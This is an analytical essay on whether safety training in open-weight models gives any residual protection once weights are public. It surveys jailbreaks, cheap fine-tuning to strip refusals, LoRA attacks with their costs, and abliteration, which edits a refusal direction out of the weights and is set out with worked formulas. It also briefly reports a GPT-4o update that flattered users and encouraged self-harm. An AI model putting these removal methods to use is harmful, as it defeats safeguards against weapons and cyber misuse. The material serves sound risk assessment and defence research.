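# Should Released AI Model Weights Be Treated as Having No Safeguards?

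## What safety training does, and the argument that release cancels it

A large language model produces text by running its input through a large set of numbers called weights, which the developer sets during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and OpenAI have all released such models, and anyone who downloads one can run it on their own machines and alter it. Developers commonly also train their models to refuse requests that appear harmful. Anyone estimating how much harm people could do with an open-weight model therefore has to decide how much protection that training provides when users are free to undo it.

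### Where the knowledge and the refusals come from

Developers build a model in stages, starting with pretraining, which is by far the most expensive. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the model makes a mistake. The result is a base model, which has learned chemistry, programming, law and whatever else was common in the data, but has no particular tendency to refuse requests.

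Post-training comes next and needs much less computing power. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards answers it wants and penalises those it doesn't. Safety training uses both to teach the model to refuse certain requests.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove. Safety training comes later and mostly changes what the model does when it recognises a harmful request. It leaves the model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry in the weights.

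*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from August 2025. The filtering was meant to limit what the models knew. OpenAI then trained them to refuse unsafe requests.

### What a hosted service adds, and what release takes away

With most closed models, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send prompts through an app or a programming interface. Refusal is then only one layer of protection, because the provider can screen prompts and answers with separate filters, watch for suspicious use, check who its customers are, and close accounts. It can also correct a mistake for all users at once. Casper and colleagues describe an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after which outside evaluators found that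 the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month from a single hosting site.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on prompts and answers | Software around the model | Whoever runs a copy can switch them off |
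| Monitoring for misuse | The provider's servers | The provider sees nothing of what happens on private machines |
| Identity checks, rate limits, account bans | The user's account | A private copy needs no account |
| Patches and withdrawal | The provider's own copy | Copies already downloaded stay as they are |
| Safety training | The weights | It travels with every copy, and holders can try to undo it |
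| Dangerous material left out of training | The weights | It stays missing unless someone supplies it |

Only the measures in the last two rows survive release, because only they are in the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only deployed safeguard that still applies after release. Their view has some weight as an admission, because the framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models.

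A released model can be partly recalled. Hosting sites can take it down, which Bengio and colleagues think is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. This does little to stop a motivated person, who can find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere.

### Jailbreaks and tampering

People get around refusals in two ways. A jailbreak changes only the prompt, for example by rewording the request or setting it in a story, and works on both hosted and downloaded models. Tampering changes the model's weights or its activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. An attacker normally needs the weights to do this, but some providers sell fine-tuning of their closed models, and researchers have used these services to override refusals. In that case, the provider can still inspect the training data and close the account.

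Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used both prompts and weight edits to attack GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI. According to a Japanese press report, ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, two attacks that changed only the model's input got it to do harmful work in 64% and 92% of tests, and a copy with edited weights complied in 100%. The test conditions differed, so the three figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, and they add that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. The first two figures are perhaps more important for someone deciding about release, because those attacks didn't require changing the weights.

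### The argument

The premises below make the case for giving released safeguards no credit. From here on, a "stripped model" means an open-weight model from which someone has largely removed the refusals, by any method.

1. Safety training teaches a model to refuse and leaves the dangerous capability in place.
2. Removing the refusals is cheap.
3. The stripped model keeps its capability.
4. One removal serves everyone, because anyone can copy the result.
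5. No known defence changes any of this.
6. So an estimate of misuse should assign the safeguards no residual protection.

Tse and colleagues come close to this conclusion. They want developers to assess an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning, rather than by the model as released.

Each premise is an empirical claim that could be false. Premise 1 would fail if safety training erased knowledge, but the evidence is against that. In the studies that Tse and colleagues review, even unlearning, which is training meant to erase knowledge, tends to obscure hazardous knowledge without removing it. Premise 1 does fail for a model that never learned the dangerous material.

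Premise 2 is false only if removing safety training takes resources comparable to the original training, or needs data or machines that few people have. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can be enough to undo safety training, so the premise generally seems to hold. It is less certain for the largest open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out that these models take a lot of hardware and skill even to run, and they expect the risk from them to be concentrated among well-resourced actors.

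Premise 3 is about side effects. If removing the refusals also ruined the model's ability to write code, the attacker would have a model that complied but was no use. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that jailbreaks that got past a model's safety training also tended to make its answers worse. But a jailbreak distorts the prompt and tampering doesn't need to, so the result doesn't automatically apply to tampering.

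Without premise 4, the argument covers only people who can do the tampering themselves. Tse and colleagues sort the possible users of a released model into four tiers: ordinary users who never modify weights, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources similar to an AI developer's. They argue that the tiers matter less than how models pass between them, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and post it for ordinary users to download. Premise 4 would be false if these modified copies mostly stayed private, or if the people who wanted them could not find or run them.

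Premise 5 is the premise that new research could most easily overturn. A tamper-resistant safeguard, meaning one that survives deliberate changes to the weights, would refute it. People who propose defences often report that theirs withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues found that the best defences hold for several hundred steps when other researchers test them. Even a breakthrough in defence would protect only models released after it, while a new attack works on every set of weights already in circulation.

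The premises also don't establish the conclusion, because they concern what people can do with a released model, while a misuse estimate concerns what they will do. Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated malicious actors remain a worry. All five premises can be true even if safeguards stop some people, such as those who ask for something dangerous on impulse and give up when the model refuses. How much this matters depends on how much of the expected harm would have come from such people.

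### Residual protection

Residual protection is the share of expected misuse harm that a released model's safeguards still prevent once removal is taken into account. The comparison is with the same model, released in the same way, with no safeguards at all:

residual protection = 1 − (expected harm with the safeguards, allowing for removal ÷ expected harm with none)

Suppose the model without safeguards would lead to 100 units of expected harm. People who would readily get a copy with the safeguards removed account for 90 of those units, and refusals would prevent half of the other 10. Expected harm then falls from 100 to 95, so residual protection is 5%. It would still be 5% even if the original model refused 99% of harmful requests in a laboratory test, because most of the harm comes from people who aren't using the original model.

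Residual protection is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how large the harm is. A model too weak to help with a cyberattack does no harm of that kind even if it never refuses anything, so an estimate of zero for its safeguards need not be worrying. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a case. Before release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, for harmful work in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its internal safety advisory group concluded that even then the model did not reach "High", the company's own threshold for serious concern in those fields. If that is right, OpenAI's decision to release did not have to depend on the model continuing to refuse harmful requests.

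If release cancels a model's safeguards, the loss matters more as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability more in larger models.

### Two measures

Experiments on stripped models need separate measures of a model's ability and its harmful compliance, the extent to which it goes along with harmful requests. Researchers usually report harmful compliance as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on a fixed list for which the model gives at least one answer that a judge counts as a success.

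That definition doesn't specify how many tries the attacker gets or who judges the answers, and both can change the result substantially. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. They also ran eight jailbreaks on three open-weight models and scored the results with several judges. One attack, which put the requests into languages with little training data, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only searched the answers for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a stricter judge. When the researchers read 50 answers from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which neither refused it nor helped the attacker.

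The stricter judge followed the rules of StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built to deal with this problem. It has 313 forbidden requests, and a language model grades each answer on whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two grades run from 1 to 5, and the benchmark rescales them to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

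"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so every refusal scores 0. An answer that is neither specific nor convincing also scores 0. An answer graded 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. To check the method, Souly and colleagues paid five people to rate 1,361 answers. Compared with their ratings, searching for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, nearly half the scale, while the StrongREJECT grader overstated it by about 0.01.

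However, Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A model that scores near 1 has stopped refusing, but it may still be no help with anything difficult.

The other measure, retained capability, is meant to fill that gap. Researchers give the original and stripped models the same general test and compare their scores. A typical choice is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The test is a proxy, since a model could keep its exam score but get worse at long practical tasks, which are closer to what a serious attacker needs.

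Fasano and colleagues made both kinds of measurement on GLM-5.3. ITmedia reports that with edited weights, the model refused about 2% to 12% of harmful requests on three test sets, including StrongREJECT's. It matched the original on science tests. It scored only a few percent lower on some of the cybersecurity tests, which leaves open how it did on the others.

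## Removing refusals by fine-tuning

The simplest way to undo safety training is to train the model further. An attacker collects harmful requests paired with compliant answers and fine-tunes the model on them. The model then also complies with harmful requests that weren't in the training data. Researchers have been doing this to safety-trained models since at least 2023, generally with very little training.

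### Why a little training is enough

Part of the explanation is that safety training doesn't change the model much in the first place. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, compared models before and after safety training to see what it had done to the weights. Most of their work used small models and an artificial language in which each input combined a task with an object. In English terms, "design a bicycle" would be safe and "design a bomb" unsafe, although the task is the same. They safety-trained these models by three standard methods and subtracted the old weights from the new ones:

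ΔW = W(after) − W(before)

The difference, ΔW, had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. It pushed the activations of unsafe inputs in directions that the original weights hardly used, so these inputs formed a separate cluster that the model could process differently.

Jain and colleagues then used ΔW as a dial. They set the weights to W(before) + α × ΔW, so that α = 0 gives the model as it was before safety training and α = 1 gives the finished one. Turning the dial changed how the model handled unsafe inputs and left its handling of safe ones about the same. With the weakest of the three methods, going past 1 even made the model more robust to jailbreaks. Similar experiments on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, two open-weight models from Meta, broadly agreed. (The "7B" means 7 billion weights, which developers also call parameters.)

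Safety training looks like a small addition to a model that otherwise works as it did before, so removing the addition should restore the earlier model. The study by Jain and colleagues explains why removal might be easy, but it focused on jailbreak prompts and did not measure how easy removal is.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. The researchers gave a base model and its safety-trained version the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

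The first few words of a reply strongly affected whether the rest was harmful. The base version of Llama 2 7B had no safety training, yet when the researchers forced its replies to begin with a few words of refusal, the share of harmful instructions that it answered harmfully fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. When they gave the safety-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it completed the answer harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

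Elementary probability shows why a model like this can pass its safety tests and still be easy to strip:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Safety training can make a model very unlikely to produce the opening tokens of a harmful answer, yet leave it almost certain to continue once it has produced them. The model then refuses, but an attacker only has to make the opening more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning does this quickly because it makes the largest corrections where the model's predictions are furthest from the example, which in a harmful example is at the opening tokens.

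Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

To check that the opening tokens were responsible, they also ran a version of the experiment with a penalty for changing the model's predictions at the start of a reply, especially over the first five tokens. The attack success rate after fine-tuning was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is good evidence for the explanation, but the penalty doesn't give an open-weight model much protection, because the attacker runs the training and can leave it out. A company that fine-tunes its own closed model for customers could use it.

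Safety training doesn't have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of training that suppresses harmful text well beyond the opening of a reply and makes a model more resistant when an attacker supplies the first words. Qi and colleagues got a similar result earlier with their own deeper training, which cut the 42.1% above to 2.8%. Fine-tuning on harmful data still worked on their model, though less well in several cases. Shallow training therefore seems to explain much of why refusals can be removed so quickly, but deeper training didn't prevent their removal.

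### The early removals

Later researchers tend to cite an earlier experiment from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, so they could change it only through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. They tested both models with 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the harmfulness rate below is the share of answers that got a 5.

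| Harmful examples in training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the models hadn't just memorised answers to particular requests. The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Qi and colleagues give no price for Llama 2, but its ten-example run took only five updates to the weights. They contrast the ten examples with the thousands or millions used in safety training. They also tried ten examples with no harmful content, which trained the models to adopt an obedient persona. This raised the harmfulness rate to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama 2.

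Users can also damage the safeguards by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on popular collections of ordinary instructions, as a business might do to adapt a model to its needs. Fine-tuning on one collection raised the harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. The researchers suggest that the models may forget some of their safety training, or that training a model to be more helpful works against training it to refuse.

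Later results show that this depends heavily on the data and the model. In the 2024 experiments on opening tokens, fine-tuning Llama 2 to summarise conversations raised its attack success rate to 23.4%, while fine-tuning it on school mathematics raised it only to 3.3%. The rate for Google's Gemma 7B stayed below 3% in both cases. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports a similar contrast in Llama 3.2 3B. With an otherwise identical procedure, the model still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after training on mathematics but only 49.6% after training on general instructions.

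Fine-tuning on harmless data isn't a reliable way to remove a model's refusals, but it still matters to a misuse estimate because people adapt open-weight models all the time. Some adapted copies will refuse less than the original, even though nobody intended it, and their users will get less protection than tests of the original would suggest.

Both models in the 2023 study were fairly old or small even then. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned the largest Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and was, they say, the most capable open-weight model at its release. Meta had given it extensive safety training, but the researchers removed most of its refusals with a budget of less than $200 and one graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip developers use to train these models. The same budget covered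 the 7B and 13B versions and Mixtral, another company's open-weight model.

They could do this on one GPU because they didn't retrain the model's own weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning technique, leaves each large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two much thinner matrices, A and B, alongside it. The model then computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. If A has 10 rows and B has 10 columns, they contain 160,000 numbers between them, or 0.25% as many. The attacker needs enough memory to hold the model but only has to train this small addition, which fits the finding that safety training was a small addition too.

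The original 70B model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, or 95%. After fine-tuning it refused 5, or 0.6%, and a person read all the answers to check for refusals that an automatic search had missed. Scores on two general tests hardly changed. The fine-tuned model also stopped refusing most of the 103 questions the team had written about copyright, a subject left out of the training examples. Its refusal rate over all the questions was 1.9%. It seems that an attacker doesn't have to train on every kind of harm, because removing refusals on some subjects tends to remove them on others.

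Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, repeated the exercise on Llama 3 at a much lower cost. With standard methods and a single GPU, removing the refusals took 5 minutes and cost under $0.50 for the 8B model, and took 45 minutes and cost under $2.50 for the 70B model. The 8B model took half an hour on a free cloud service. Newer methods reduced the times to one minute for the 8B model and 30 minutes for the 70B model. Volkov works at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, and two of the three people behind the Llama 2 work also worked there.

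Volkov also points out that the finished addition takes up less than 100 megabytes and that anyone with a copy of Llama 3 can attach it, so only one person has to pay the $2.50.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the 2025 experiments

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. This raised the question of whether fine-tuning could also remove refusals from such models, since they might, in principle, notice while reasoning that a request is harmful. Within weeks, researchers working with FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in Berkeley, California, tested this in *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025).

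However, they fine-tuned a 70B Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, not R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. They tried only jailbreak prompts on the full R1. This is easy to miss because their summary says that R1's guardrails can be stripped.

The 70B model refused nearly everything on StrongREJECT before fine-tuning. Afterwards it refused very little and scored above 80% for harmfulness. Three closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, fine-tuned through commercial cloud services, also scored above 80%. The 70B model's ability to reason didn't protect it, and its resistance wasn't concentrated in one area. Across more than 30 versions of the attack, every test question was answered at least seven times.

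The method combined the two kinds of attack that people use against refusals. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak, then used that jailbreak when asking it questions. In the full paper, *Jailbreak-Tuning*, which followed in July, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that this approach did at least as well as any other attack they tried on the closed models. They also varied the amount of harmful data used to fine-tune two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and found that ten examples could be enough to remove refusals almost entirely. Training an open-weight model took 15 minutes on average.

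In February, the researchers said they planned to fine-tune the full R1 for this paper. The only open-weight models the paper lists are the two 8B ones, so it doesn't show what removing refusals from R1 itself would cost.

More recent safety training doesn't seem to have made refusals harder to remove. Murphy and colleagues found that newer closed models were in several cases more vulnerable than older ones. TamperBench, a set of tests for tampering, removed refusals from all 21 open-weight models it covered.

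### What the prices leave out

The published figures are easy to misread as a steady fall in price. They cover different things:

| Year | Model | Size | Reported cost or time | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | Not public | Under $0.20 | OpenAI's fee for one run | Qi and colleagues |
| 2023 | Llama 2 | 7B, 13B and 70B | Under $200 | GPU rental and making the training data | Lermen and colleagues |
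| 2024 | Llama 3 | 8B | Under $0.50, 5 minutes | GPU rental for one run | Volkov |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | 70B | Under $2.50, 45 minutes | GPU rental for one run | Volkov |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 | 8B | 15 minutes on average | Computing time for one run | Murphy and colleagues |
| 2025 | Several closed models | Not public | About $50, 1.5 to 4 hours | Average for one run | Murphy and colleagues |

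Most of the apparent 80-fold drop in the cost of removing refusals from a 70B model between 2023 and 2024 could come from a difference in what the two budgets include. The $200 budget covers making the training data. Volkov's budget doesn't, because he reused about 23,000 question-and-answer pairs from that project and an earlier one. The computing also got faster.

The lowest reported costs also leave out failed attempts. Murphy and colleagues tried more than 30 versions of their attack in the R1 work. One produced a model that refused just 1.7% of requests and scored over 93% for harmfulness. It looked like their best result until they read its answers, which were much worse because the model had stopped reasoning. An attacker who relied on the score would have kept the wrong model, and noticing the problem takes time and some knowledge of the subject.

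Most of these prices also exclude staff time, but Murphy and colleagues report it for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had recently opened to fine-tuning. They needed ten minutes of an engineer's time and less than an hour in all, but they had already spent months developing the method and had their data and software ready. Everyone who carried out these removals was an experienced researcher, so the studies didn't measure how much longer a beginner would take.

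For models of up to about 70B parameters, this probably shouldn't change the estimate much. If an attacker needs several weeks of a skilled engineer's time on top of the computing, the total might be thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. That would deter a casual user but not a criminal group with a plan for making money. It is also a small fraction of the cost of training a capable model. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.576 million, a figure that *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes as mostly self-reported and disputed. Critics generally think the true cost was higher, which would make the cost of removal an even smaller fraction.

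### The largest open-weight models

The prices above cover models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the strongest open-weight models are now far larger. The clearest demonstration of fine-tuning above that size is in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which reports that OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss, whose larger version has roughly 120 billion parameters. OpenAI did this with an extra stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks after OpenAI adjusted the training slightly. This shows that removal was possible, but not that it was cheap, because OpenAI had plenty of computing power and knew the model better than any attacker would.

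Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is more than 20 times larger again, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July 2026 as a download of about 1.56 terabytes. It also says users can now remove the model's safety behaviour with minimal fine-tuning, but it bases this claim on earlier research, not on a test of K3.

The inference is reasonable, but the hardware is a real obstacle. A common data-centre GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3's weights alone would fill about 20 of them before any training began. Lermen and colleagues could fit their largest model on one. An attacker who wants to fine-tune K3 has to rent a cluster of machines and know how to divide the training among them. Fewer people can do this than can run a standard script on a single GPU.

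A rough calculation suggests that the cost would still be manageable. If it rose in proportion to parameter count, Volkov's $2.50 for a 70B model would become about $24 for the full DeepSeek-R1 and $100 for K3. These figures are certainly too low for a real attempt, since they exclude the overhead of running many machines together and everything the original $2.50 left out. However, K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, and this should reduce the computation needed. Even if the estimate for K3 is too low by a factor of 100, the cost would be $10,000, which is beyond most hobbyists but well within reach of a company or a serious criminal group.

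There is more direct evidence that other methods can remove refusals from very large models. Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026), in *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, edited the weights of 24 open-weight models without further training. One was Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, and they could target its cybersecurity refusals specifically. Fasano and colleagues' edited copy of GLM-5.3 is further evidence. Both results make it less likely that size itself protects a model, but neither includes a price for fine-tuning a very large one.

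At least one result goes against them. *White box attacks on the best open weight model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to change Kimi K2.5's behaviour by adjusting its activations as it ran. Several versions of the technique were extremely effective at removing the model's bias in favour of the Chinese government, but significantly less effective at removing its refusals. This is one person's experiment with simple methods, and fine-tuning is usually a stronger attack. Still, it is a reason not to assume that methods that work on an 8B model will work as easily on one a hundred times larger.

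The missing price may matter less to a misuse estimate than it seems to, because an attacker might not need to change the weights at all. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 open-weight model, on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but three attacks that changed only the text sent to DeepSeek's hosted service succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases in every area. The researchers estimated that the easiest attack took 15 minutes of effort and the hardest took 150. The easiest was a jailbreak posted publicly for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked without modification.

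Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. If that is typical of the largest models, someone who can't afford to fine-tune one loses little by using a prompt instead.

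## Removing refusals by editing a direction in the model

Abliteration removes a model's refusals, usually without further training or examples of harmful answers. Whoever does it finds the pattern of activations that leads the model to refuse, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer produce that pattern. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that this works on 13 open-weight models trained to hold conversations and follow instructions, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

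### The refusal direction

A model's activations for each token form a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and each layer of the model adds something to the list. Mathematically, the list is a vector, or a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

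d = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

The vector d runs from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. Dividing d by its length gives the refusal direction, r, which has length 1 and points the same way.

To test whether r really controls refusal, the researchers both added and removed it. Adding means replacing an activation x with x + d. Removing means subtracting whatever part of x lies along r:

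x′ = x − (r·x)r

Here r·x is the dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. When r has length 1, the dot product measures how far x extends along r.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. The average harmless request sits at (7, 1) and the average harmful one at (10, 5), so d = (3, 4). Its length is 5, which makes r = (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful average, r·x = 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10, and removal gives

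x′ = (10, 5) − 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3)

For the harmless average, r·x = 5, and x′ is again (4, −3). The two averages are now the same, so the model can't use the difference between them to decide whether to refuse. Another harmful request at (14, 2) would move to (8, −6), which still differs from (4, −3). Removal deletes only what lies along r, and the model keeps everything else that distinguishes one request from another. Adding d has the opposite effect, moving the average harmless request from (7, 1) to (10, 5), where the average harmful one was.

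Before editing, the real models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Removing r made them refuse far fewer, and adding d made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Together, these results suggest that the models need r to refuse and that r is enough to cause a refusal.

An attacker doesn't have to repeat the subtraction for every token. If a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W and adds the result to the activations, removing r from that result gives

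Wh − r(r·Wh) = (W − rrᵀW)h

where rrᵀ is the matrix that picks out the part of a vector lying along r. Replacing W with W − rrᵀW therefore has the same effect permanently. The edited model is an ordinary set of weights that runs on standard software.

Arditi and colleagues estimate that editing a 70B model this way costs under $5 in computing, about the same as fine-tuning. The method mainly saves preparation work, since an attacker needs a list of harmful requests but no answers to them.

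The edit's effect varied with the model and the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, three edited Qwen models gave harmful answers 78% to 84% of the time, compared with 7% to 9.5% before the edit. The edited Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers 4.4% of the time with its default system prompt and 62.9% of the time without it. The higher figure is the relevant one for released weights, because anyone who runs their own copy can leave the system prompt out.

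The edit also seemed to do little damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three general tests changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four abliteration tools on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and found more variation. Changes in school mathematics scores ranged from a 1.5-point gain to an 18.8-point drop, depending on the tool and the model.

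Arditi and colleagues described their work as an existence proof and said that their way of finding the direction r was probably not the best one. They also warned that r might represent something other than refusal, such as harm or danger.

### One direction or several

The number of directions that control refusal could determine how hard abliteration is. If a model's refusals all depend on one direction, a single edit removes them. If several directions can each produce a refusal, deleting one might leave the others working, and developers might be able to make models more resistant by spreading refusal over more directions.

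Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found more than one direction that controls refusal. Instead of averaging activations, they searched for directions that made a model refuse when added and comply when removed, without much changing its answers to harmless requests. In every model they tested, they found cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions. A cone here is the set of directions made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts. In two dimensions, it is everything between two arrows at right angles.

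Larger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions, possibly because they have more room for distinct directions. Within one Qwen family, the 1.5B model represents each token with 1,536 numbers, and the 14B model uses 5,120. At every size, however, the worst directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew.

A cone of refusal directions could still be one mechanism that responds to many similar inputs. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one direction could weaken another in later layers, even when the two were at right angles. They therefore looked for directions that didn't affect each other, and found several that still controlled refusal to some extent. In a 2B Gemma model, removing four of these together worked better than removing the mean-difference direction. This is good evidence that refusal in that model has more than one part, but weaker evidence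 that the model resists abliteration, because removing the mean-difference direction alone worked nearly as well.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of criminal requests, unanswerable questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). Yet adding almost any of them made the models refuse more often, whether or not a request was harmful. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the replies. For instance, one direction produced replies about not being human, and another produced moral judgements.

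Removal was more selective. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on three models with a mixed pool of requests that the models had refused. In 30 of the 33 combinations, removing a direction based on one kind of refusal reversed fewer than 40% of the refusals. Removing a single direction averaged over all 11 kinds reversed between 69.5% and 87.1%. Removing one direction could therefore reverse most refusals, provided that the direction reflected their full variety. A failed attempt at abliteration may result more from the attacker's choice of direction than from the model's resistance.

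Recognising harm and refusing also appear to be separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activations in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at two points in the input. At the end of the user's request, the activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole input, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The researchers then took harmless requests and added a question about whether each could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction left it at no.

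Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal signal of whether a request is harmful. A model whose refusals have been removed may therefore still detect harmful requests while answering them. A company hosting the model could use that signal to filter requests, but the owner of a private copy has no reason to.

The most direct test of the number of directions supports the original claim, at least for small models. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of directions that can reliably both cause and suppress a behaviour, where adding more brings little further improvement. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in both models they tested, which had 3 and 8 billion parameters. Three ways of calculating it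 gave different directions that worked about equally well. But when the researchers instructed a model to refuse every request, including harmless ones, even five directions didn't fully control the refusals.

These findings can be reconciled. Wollschläger and colleagues found that many directions can affect refusal, but an attacker may not have to remove them all. If the directions overlap or contribute to the same decision, removing a well-chosen one may be enough. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a study of Llama 3 8B that is consistent with this explanation. The study found one dominant direction and several smaller ones that adjust its effect. However, almost all the evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and safety training may have changed since developers released them.

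### Whether newer models resist better

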